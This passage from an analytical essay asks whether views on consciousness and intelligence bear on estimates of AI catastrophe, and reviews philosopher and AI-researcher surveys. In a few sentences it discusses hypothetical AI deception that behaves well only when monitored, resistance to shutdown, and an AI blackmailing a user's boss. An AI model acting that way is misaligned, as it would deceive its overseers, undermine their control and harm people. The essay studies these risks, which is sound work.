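Functionalism can also lower an estimate of p(doom). If AI systems replaced humans and went on to live happy lives, some functionalists might conclude that the future had kept most of its value, while someone who thinks machines feel nothing would conclude that nobody was left to enjoy it. It's unclear how large either adjustment should be because, as Butlin and Lappas point out, we don't know how to weigh an AI's suffering against a human's or even how to count the AI systems that might suffer. Neither adjustment changes a forecast of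 what will happen, so two people could agree on the probability of every possible future and still give different values of p(doom).

### Whether only a sentient system could be dangerous

Functionalism would matter much more if only a sentient system could have goals of its own. Someone who believed this, and also thought machines could never be sentient, could dismiss the idea of an AI deciding to turn on people. Some forecasters have tied risk to sentience, and Searle defended the connection in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the prospect of superintelligent computers killing us all by themselves "is not a real danger". He argued that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, and that real malice requires consciousness.

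In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström grants Searle's Chinese room argument and shows that Searle still can't use it to rule out an uprising. Searle admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain. A human can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so such a computer can form an internal state that affects its behavior in the same way. Häggström calls this state a "z-desire", where z stands for zombie.

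Chess programs already have z-desires. A program that tunes itself by playing many games may start putting both its rooks on the same file in certain positions because this has helped it win, even though no programmer told it to. Knowing that the program doesn't really want to do this wouldn't help an opponent beat it.

The difference between simulating something and doing it matters in some cases, since a simulated flood gets nobody wet. But a simulated bookkeeper with access to the company's bank account can pay real bills, and a simulated hacker with an internet connection can break into a real hospital's computers. Simulated planning can likewise have real effects, and the argument for risk depends only on planning.

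The argument also doesn't require malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is explicitly neutral about consciousness. It also gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. The software efficiently did what its code specified, which was not what the programmers intended. A much more capable system with the same sort of mistake in its goals could do far more damage without malice.

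*The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that an unconscious system could deceive people by behaving well only when it can tell they are monitoring it.

Another version of the objection relies on self-maintenance instead of experience. According to Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, values exist because living things have to keep themselves alive. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water, whereas a language model whose power failed would stop without trying to restore it. Its goals come from its users, and evolution never gave it a drive to survive or dominate. This version is better than Searle's because it is a claim about what AI systems will do, so it could turn out to be wrong.

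An AI without inner drives lacks only the goals it would have for its own sake, and a goal it takes from a user can still cause trouble. Heylighen's own example is an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with, though the AI has no stake in the outcome. Instrumental convergence doesn't require inner drives either, since an AI ordered to finish a long project has a reason to avoid being switched off halfway through. Heylighen expects guardrails to prevent obvious wrongs such as blackmail. They may, but safety then depends on how good the guardrails are.

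Part of the disagreement may be over what "conscious" means. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from functional consciousness, which probably increases with a system's intelligence and so matters for safety. A person who says AI will become dangerous when it "wakes up" may mean only that it will model its own situation and act accordingly, which doesn't require feelings.

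VanRullen quotes a thought experiment about phenomenal consciousness from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. You have analyzed a program and concluded that running it will destroy the human race. Someone then tells you that running it will also create consciousness. Russell says this makes no difference to your prediction, and he's surely right. But in his example you already know what the program will do. A forecaster doesn't, and might reasonably treat consciousness as evidence about how a system will behave.

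It isn't obvious what a researcher's view on AI consciousness would imply about their estimate of risk. VanRullen thinks existential risk depends directly on intelligence, not consciousness, but he discusses some indirect connections. Consciousness may be necessary for empathy, so conscious AIs might be less inclined to hurt people, although humans are conscious and have created most existential threats so far. A conscious AI might also turn on people because they had mistreated it.

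The idea that some advanced abilities may require consciousness would help a skeptic of AI catastrophe most. If they do, anyone who thinks machines can't be conscious has a good reason to expect AI progress to stall. But that person also has to accept that nothing computers already do requires consciousness, and the list of abilities that might still require it gets shorter as AI improves.

The risk from AI might depend more on what people and AIs believe about AI consciousness than on whether AIs are conscious. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) argues that one of the most likely causes of human extinction or disempowerment is that AIs or humans come to see AIs as ends in themselves. An AI that believed it was conscious might conclude that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's. Hoel therefore proposes designing systems to which no credible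 theory of consciousness could apply. He expects that an AI with good reason to think it was not conscious would have no selfish moral reason to resist shutdown.

This would reassure us only about an AI that acts on its moral conclusions. Critics of the argument from moral realism find that assumption (premise 3) the hardest to accept. A paperclip maximizer would resist shutdown because shutdown means fewer paperclips, whatever it believed about its inner life. Hoel accepts that other dangers would remain, including undetectable deception and human misuse.

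His worry about humans is more convincing. If many people come to believe that AIs are conscious, they may give them legal rights or refuse to switch them off. The spread of functionalism could therefore increase the risk even if functionalism is false. Someone who rejects it could, without contradiction, raise their risk estimate because other people accept it.

### One general ability, or many

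Theories of intelligence affect an estimate through what they imply about how capable AI can become, how quickly, and how much power its capabilities would bring. The theory that fits most naturally with worry treats intelligence as one general ability to achieve goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces Legg and Hutter's version of this theory to Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned their definition into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

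$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complex ones.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with K = 1 and a complex one with K = 3, with weights of 1/2 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets a weighted total of 0.5. An all-rounder that scores 0.7 and 0.9 gets about 0.46. The specialist counts as more intelligent even though it fails completely in the complex environment, which may be the one where a dangerous AI would have to operate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their performance in many environments but rejects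 Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to justify these weights.

Anyone can reduce intelligence to a single number by choosing how to weight different abilities, but we can't tell from that number whether an AI that is excellent at programming will also be good at persuasion or military strategy. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a bundle of skills will expect larger and longer-lasting gaps between such abilities. That is a reason to expect more warning before an AI has the full range of dangerous abilities, and perhaps to give a lower estimate of catastrophe.

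Doubts about the concept of intelligence aren't a reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems that design better ones still. Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion can do without the word "intelligence". It needs some ability G, such as programming, where systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Increases in G must also lead to increases in some other ability H that we care about, such as doing science or taking over the world. Whether a given H rises with G is a substantive question, and Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely to do so than the capacity to be happy.

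The argument also depends on continued gains. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% improvement in one generation of AI leads to only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after that. If the gains kept halving forever, the final system would be only about 21% better than the original. If every generation instead improved on the last by 10%, the fiftieth would be more than 100 times better than the original. We can't tell from a definition of intelligence which pattern is more realistic.

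Some people think that intelligence requires a body that can sense and act. If so, systems trained mostly on text will eventually reach a limit, which makes a technical plateau more likely. But the limit would last only until someone gave the systems a way to sense and act, and AI companies have already connected their models to users' files and devices. Heylighen thinks that even an ordinary robot body wouldn't give an AI feelings, because the robot would lack an organism's constant struggle to stay alive. But he also describes today's language models as remarkably intelligent, so his view gives little reason to expect machines without that struggle to be less capable.

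In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the property that matters for AI's impact is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that focusing on intelligence is a mistake. They think how much power an AI has depends heavily on what people and institutions do with it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate species.

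Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates their argument with legal research. Creating a better language model is invention, using it to improve a research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage takes time. If the argument is right, society has longer to find and fix problems, which helps both oversight and alignment. An AI could also excel on tests and still change very little until organizations reorganized their work around it.

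*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's impacts may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. That seems fair. Electricity also spread slowly, but it could not invent or sell improvements to itself. AI systems that did much of this work could shorten every stage of development and adoption. Slow adoption isn't necessarily safe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a system with fairly limited abilities may become highly consequential if it is used everywhere or has a critical job.

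### The shortest path to an estimate

Of the three commitments, a theory of intelligence bears most directly on estimates of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that skill in one area brings skill in most others, and that better AI systems will build still better ones, already has a reason to expect systems that people can't control. A physicalist has to add those same beliefs, because knowing that human-level AI is possible doesn't show when it will arrive or how far it will go. Functionalists have to explain how consciousness would change a machine's behavior, and they may not know whether to raise or lower their estimate.

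But theories of intelligence are also the least metaphysical of the three. They do include a question about what intelligence is, or perhaps about how best to use the word, and no experiment could show that Legg and Hutter's definition is true and Chollet's false. Chalmers, however, dropped the word and kept his argument, which then relied on claims about which abilities improve together and whether gains in AI design shrink from one generation to the next. These claims are empirical, even if they're hard to test in advance. Psychologists have long studied how closely people's scores on different mental tests are related, and AI researchers can do the same with models, though Chalmers notes that a correlation among humans may not hold among machines. The dispute over normal technology is mostly empirical too. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction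 and a recommendation, none of which is a theory of what intelligence fundamentally is.

Heylighen's claim that intelligence is inherently value-laden looks more metaphysical. If it's true by definition, it doesn't reduce the risk, because a machine that pursued a terrible goal with great skill would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent. If it's a claim about what physical computers can do, as the frame problem suggests, someone could refute it by building such a machine.

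A correlation between views of intelligence and p(doom) is hard to interpret. Suppose a survey found that people who see intelligence as one general ability give higher estimates. Some might have reached that view through philosophy. Others might hold it because they have watched AI models improve at many unrelated tasks at once, and that evidence would explain both their view of intelligence and their estimate.

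## What the PhilPapers surveys show about philosophers' views

If metaphysical views affect catastrophe estimates, the effect on a group depends on how many of its members hold each view and which combinations of views they hold. David Bourget and David Chalmers collected data on both in two large surveys of professional philosophers, which they ran in 2009 and 2020 for PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical writing.

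### Who took part and how they answered

In the 2009 survey, 931 philosophers from 99 departments, mostly leading ones in English-speaking countries, answered 30 questions. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, including people in many other countries who publish in English, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. Everyone received the same 40 main questions and at least 10 from a list of 60 additional ones. Anyone could answer more, and 925 answered all 100.

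Respondents could accept a view, lean toward it, or choose another option, such as being undecided. The published shares combine "accept" and "lean toward", so the share for physicalism includes both convinced physicalists and people who only slightly favor it. This matters because merely leaning toward a view can't change a person's catastrophe estimate very much. For the 2020 correlations, Bourget and Chalmers scored each person's attitude to a view from -2 (reject) to 2 (accept), with 0 for neutral answers.

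Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among the 2020 respondents as among the philosophers invited. Adjusting for specialism and gender lowers support for moral realism and physicalism by only about two percentage points each, though respondents may have differed from the other philosophers invited in ways nobody measured.

### How many philosophers hold each view

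The shares in the table are from PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020. The remaining respondents gave other answers. For the question about consciousness, the table shows the two most popular of the five named options.

| Topic | One answer | Another answer | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism: 62% | Moral anti-realism: 26% | 1,719 |
| Moral motivation | Internalism: 41% | Externalism: 39% | 1,429 |
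| Mind | Physicalism: 52% | Non-physicalism: 32% | 1,733 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism: 33% | Dualism: 22% | 1,020 |
| Some current AI systems are conscious | Accept: 3% | Reject: 82% | 1,092 |
| Some future AI systems are conscious | Accept: 39% | Reject: 27% | 1,092 |
| Chinese room | Understands: 18% | Doesn't understand: 67% | 1,031 |
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | Survival: 27% | Death: 54% | 1,016 |

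About a third of respondents neither accepted nor rejected consciousness in future AI systems. The question was about whether *some* future systems are conscious and gave no date, so even a philosopher who expected a single conscious machine in the year 3000 could say yes. The answers about current systems date from autumn 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they're poor evidence of what philosophers think about today's models.

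Far more philosophers think some future AI system will be conscious than think the Chinese room understands Chinese. A philosopher can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, because Searle's argument doesn't rule out a conscious machine that does more than run a program.

Moral realism is reassuring about AI mainly when combined with internalism. Most philosophers are moral realists, but probably only a minority hold both views. If the two were independent, about a quarter of philosophers would hold both (0.62 × 0.41 ≈ 0.25). The true share is probably a little lower, because moral realism had a correlation of 0.19 with externalism in the 2009 data, which fits Dung's expectation.

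Philosophers' answers also seem to change slowly. Among people who took both surveys, the share favoring physicalism went from 61% to 59%, and the share favoring moral realism from 55% to 56%. Some individuals may have switched in opposite directions, which these totals would not show. Still, if a group's catastrophe estimates shifted sharply within a year or two, a change in its metaphysical views would be an unlikely explanation.

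### Which views go together

The strongest correlation in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* for 2009 was 0.56, between moral realism and cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false. This is partly a matter of definition, since it's hard to think that some moral judgments are true while denying that they can be true or false. Non-physicalism about the mind correlated at 0.50 with non-naturalism about philosophy, which is roughly the view that philosophy isn't continuous with science. Physicalism and atheism correlated at 0.39.

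For comparison, *The psychology of philosophy* (Yaden and Anderson, 2021) gives correlations of about 0.40 between adults' height and weight and about 0.14 between taking ibuprofen and feeling less pain. Whether a philosopher is an atheist therefore predicts their view of the mind about as well as a person's height predicts their weight, accounting for about 15% of the variation.

Bourget and Chalmers also ran a factor analysis on the 2009 answers, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain many correlations. They called the main dimension "anti-naturalism". Philosophers who score high on it tend to believe in God and in a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism, and to reject physicalism. They also tend to think that zombies, beings physically identical to us but without experience, are possible. Other dimensions included one for objectivism and Platonism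 and one for rationalism.

When Yaden and Anderson checked these dimensions in a new sample, only anti-naturalism was reliable enough to use with confidence. Their own analysis produced two dimensions. One included non-physicalism and theism, and the other included moral realism and realism about the external world and science. The two dimensions correlated at 0.32, so philosophers who reject physicalism are somewhat more likely to hold these realist views, but many philosophers combine physicalism with moral realism.

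These connections would make a correlation between physicalism and p(doom) hard to interpret. Physicalists are less likely than other philosophers to believe in God (the correlation was -0.52 in 2020) and slightly less likely to be moral realists. If they also gave higher catastrophe estimates, it might be because they think a brain is a machine that engineers can match, because they don't expect God to intervene, or because they don't expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths. A survey would have to measure all these beliefs to distinguish between the explanations.

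But philosophers' views are too loosely connected to form a few complete worldviews. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers looked for common dimensions in 101 variables drawn from the answers. The largest dimension accounted for 12.3% of the variation and the next for 8.8%. Theism and physicalism were the two best single predictors of the other answers, but each accounted for only 3.5% of their variation. If philosophers are typical, even detailed knowledge of someone's views on God and the mind would not be enough to predict most of their other philosophical opinions.

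### Views about machine minds

Philosophers' answers to the question about mind uploading suggest that it's mostly about personal identity, not machines. In 2020, expecting to survive uploading had a correlation of 0.65 with expecting to survive a teletransporter, which destroys your body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter, without any computer having to think. The correlation between expecting to survive uploading and accepting consciousness in AI systems was only 0.36. A philosopher might think that an upload would be conscious but would be somebody else. Expecting to survive uploading also had a correlation of 0.36 with the psychological view of personal identity, on which you continue to exist as long as your psychology does.

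The blog post *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports weak correlations among several answers, including attributing consciousness to future AI systems, believing that a person would survive uploading, and favoring the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly branches. It suggests that people may dislike many-worlds because it threatens their conception of the self. If so, these questions partly measure how comfortable people are with the idea of being copied, which has no obvious bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

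More surprisingly, views of the mind seem to be only modestly related to views on AI consciousness. Bourget and Chalmers published a list of the strongest correlations, down to 0.35. The list includes a 0.35 correlation between dualism and denying that the Chinese room understands, but it omits the correlations of views on AI consciousness with physicalism, functionalism and dualism. Those three are therefore probably weaker than 0.35, and each would account for less than about 12% of the variation in views on AI consciousness.

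Specialists' answers also give no sign that physicalism reliably leads philosophers to believe in conscious machines. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down answers by specialty for departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009. Among philosophers of cognitive science, 78% favored physicalism, compared with 59% of all philosophers in these departments. The two groups differed much less on consciousness in future AI systems, which 50% and 43% accepted. Applied ethicists were the most likely of the listed groups to accept it, at 63%. Only 44 philosophers of cognitive science and 35 applied ethicists answered this question, so chance could account for some of these differences.

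### Personality and other traits

A person's temperament might influence both their philosophy and their forecasts. William James thought temperament biases philosophers more than any of their premises do. Yaden and Anderson tested this idea by giving the 2009 questions to 314 professional philosophers, 264 of them professors, along with measures of personality, wellbeing, numeracy and life experiences. They sent the survey to 3,683 people and advertised it on a blog and on social media, so the participants partly selected themselves.

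They compared each trait with 70 philosophical views. With that many comparisons, some correlations will look significant by chance, so they multiplied each p-value (the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship) by 70. After this correction, no correlation between a philosophical view and a personality trait was significant. Weak links are still possible, because with 314 people only correlations of about 0.19 or more could reach significance, and the questionnaire had just two items for each of the five personality traits.

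Some other traits still predicted philosophers' views after Yaden and Anderson applied the correction. Philosophers who said they were interested in numerical information, such as tables and graphs in news stories, were more likely to be physicalists (0.20) and consequentialists (0.22). Neither self-rated ability with numbers nor performance on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers predicted physicalism after the correction.

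Philosophers' views also correlated with their experiences and politics. Physicalism correlated at -0.45 with having had a profound religious experience and at -0.22 with right-leaning politics. Moral realism correlated at -0.21 with using psychedelics. We can't tell the direction of cause from these figures. A religious experience might lead someone to reject physicalism, or people who already reject it might be more likely to interpret an experience as religious.

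Any of these traits could be a confounder. Someone who enjoys statistics might be drawn to physicalism and also be more willing to trust a numerical model of AI progress. If that trust raised their catastrophe estimate, physicalism would be correlated with p(doom) without affecting it. The correlation would probably be small, however. If interest in numbers, which has a correlation of 0.2 with physicalism, had a correlation of 0.3 with catastrophe estimates and was the only connection between the two, physicalism and the estimates would have a correlation of 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. Religious experience could produce a larger correlation, since its link with physicalism is more than twice as strong.

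### Why these correlations can't be extended to risk

Neither PhilPapers survey included a question about AI catastrophe. The 30 questions from 2009, which Yaden and Anderson reused, don't mention AI. The 2020 survey covered consciousness in AI systems, the Chinese room and uploading, but not whether AI might harm anyone. Bourget and Chalmers chose the 2020 questions after many rounds of suggestions, and wanted ones that at least half of the philosophers they invited would be familiar with. A question about p(doom) might not have met that standard at the time.

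Combining correlations from different surveys would not fill this gap. Suppose that philosophers who accept functionalism tend to expect conscious AI, and that AI researchers who expect conscious AI tend to give higher catastrophe estimates. It would not follow that functionalists give higher estimates, even if both correlations came from the same people.

Two views can each be related to a third for different reasons and still be uncorrelated with each other. For example, if someone rolls six dice many times, the total has a correlation of about 0.41 with the first die, because a high roll on that die raises the total. The total has the same correlation with the second die. But the two dice don't affect each other, so the correlation between them is zero.

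In general, if A and B have a correlation of $r_{AB}$, and B and C have a correlation of $r_{BC}$, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}$$

If both known correlations are 0.4, this range runs from -0.68 to 1. Multiplying the correlations gives the right answer in the example about interest in numbers only because that example assumes physicalism and catastrophe estimates have no other connection.

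Such a chain reverses in the 2009 survey. Moral realism had a correlation of 0.32 with scientific realism, which is roughly the view that our best scientific theories describe the world accurately, including things we can't observe. Scientific realism had a correlation of 0.16 with physicalism. Moral realists were nevertheless less likely to be physicalists, with a correlation of -0.20, whereas the chain would suggest they were slightly more likely to be. A plausible explanation is that some philosophers accept scientific realism because they believe in objective truths of many kinds, including moral ones, while others accept it because they trust science and are suspicious of anything it doesn't describe.

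When the two known correlations are equal, each has to be above about 0.71 to guarantee that the third is positive. The only two answers on the 2020 list that were that strongly correlated were belief in God and the belief that a designer explains why the laws of physics allow life. The correlations involving AI consciousness are much weaker. To find out whether functionalists give higher catastrophe estimates, someone has to ask the same people about functionalism and about the risk of catastrophe.

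## How AI researchers' risk estimates vary, and with what

In 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how fast they expected AI to progress and what consequences they expected. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts has run this survey since 2016. The 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports in detail how their catastrophe estimates varied with the wording of the question and with who was answering.

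### Four ways of asking about catastrophe

In one question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist someday. It defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Nearly all of them also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

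| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact is extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

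The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Answers to the broadest extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. Many were also unsure whether outcomes would be good or bad. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

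Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. But respondents asked about control gave higher estimates on average. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Nobody saw both wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit lowered the mean so little that the difference could easily be due to chance. Either respondents expect most of the risk to come within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

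Roughly the same group of people gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9% when asked about overall impact, but gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average of about 17% across the three extinction wordings. The overall-impact question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise its average, if anything. Some respondents may think that humanity could be severely disempowered without the outcome being extremely bad. That question's format may also lower the average, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

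Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI will reach human level. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their combined answers put that 50% chance 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, although the two milestones seem nearly the same.

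The largest wording effect appeared in a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace is cautious about this result because, as far as she knows, it has been observed only once. She also doubts that researchers write 5% when they mean 0.0001%, since they would more naturally round to 0% or 1%. That seems right, but researchers might still give a different number after seeing the examples.

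### Who gives higher estimates

Researchers' backgrounds were only weakly related to their estimates in 2023. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% among those who did their undergraduate study in Asia and 5% among those who did it in North America or Europe. It was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Thinking about AI risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5%. The year researchers began their PhD and how often they had been cited had little influence on their view of the overall outcome.

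Even the differences by region and prior thought depend on the question. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all of these groups. For extremely *good* outcomes, the median was 15% among respondents from Asia and 10% among North Americans, so calling the Asian respondents more pessimistic would be misleading.

Academia and industry have equal medians, but companies may still differ from one another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth in AI abilities than staff at the leading AI companies. This disagreement is about AI progress rather than risk, and 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

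The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the mean for the broadest extinction question barely changed. A separate survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% on a similar question, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

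Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when about 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 38% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys may not have sampled comparable groups, and these results measure preferences about the pace of AI development, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

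*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three researchers who have also given high estimates in public. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak out, so they aren't evidence about the typical researcher. Their numbers are also hard to compare, because Hubinger could expect far more than 10% over a century and Williams could expect far less than 70% if governments act.

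### Top worries, and people who are already worried

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and the most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Adding every answer about superintelligent or sentient systems, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%.

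This is compatible with the AI Impacts results because the surveys measure different things. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen, and may well worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a median of 5% or 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment, and 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. An open question also records only what comes to mind first. Karanam has good reason to say that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but we can't infer from this that they consider it very unlikely.

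Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, gave estimates at the high end in a February 2026 poll. The 59 whose answers the organizers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". People who think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe seldom make a career of preventing one, so one would expect a high average from this group whatever the true risk is.

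Selection raised the leaders' average estimate but didn't bring their estimates closer together. They work on the same problem and attend the same events, yet their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, about the same as among AI researchers in general. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only -0.25, so expected timing accounted for about 6% of the variation.

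The leaders disagreed partly about what counts as disempowerment. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Views about machine minds could affect such judgments.

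A public audience gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the broadest AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience was self-selected, and the organizers also added a parenthetical about "unimpeded" development, offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, and asked more than two years later. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

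### Whether the AI Impacts survey leans toward alarm

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For example, some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher believes. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

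Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question about overall impact, but not to the three extinction questions, which have no such instruction. The overall question produced the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption probably didn't inflate the headline figures. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because it's unclear what respondents to the vaguer questions had in mind. However, the wording that named a mechanism, loss of control, led to higher estimates, so more detail might not make the answers less alarming.

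Skeptics may also have stopped answering when they saw questions about extinction. AI Impacts replies that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the missing 5%, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question, were the least concerned of all, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still an estimate of 5%. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

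This reply addresses drop-out, but not the 85% of contacted researchers who never took part. AI Impacts tried to limit bias from non-response by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Highly cited researchers (1,000 citations or more) responded at only 69% of the overall rate, which supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that the survey attracts more junior people. But citation counts had little relation to the answers. The most convincing evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so activists can't be producing that figure. Researchers who dismiss the whole topic might still be less likely to respond, and comparing citations and employers wouldn't detect that.

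The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem because its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may also overrepresent those who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, which could raise their estimates of risk, or expect it to go well, which could lower them.

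### What unstable answers mean for prediction

Question wording explains very little of the spread in researchers' estimates. Differences between the three extinction questions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the 2023 answers. A new wording that added three points to everyone's estimate also wouldn't weaken any correlation, because the people with the highest estimates would still have the highest.

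Background views predict researchers' risk estimates less well when a question's wording shifts different people's answers by different amounts. Suppose the same researchers answered two equally good versions of a question, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.5. If the shifts were otherwise random, even a perfectly measured background view could correlate with either set at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. A view that correlated at 0.4 with people's stable opinion would then correlate at 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.28, with their survey answers, and would seem to account for 8% of the variation instead of 16%.

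The averages for different groups don't show how consistent each person's answers are. AI Impacts has published anonymized responses, so researchers could check how closely each person's answer about extremely bad outcomes matches their answer about extinction. This would give only a rough estimate, because the two questions differ in substance as well as wording. Asking the same people the same question again in different words would be a better test. If their answers change a lot, no background view, metaphysical or otherwise, can predict them closely.

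## Surveys that ask about machine minds and about risk together

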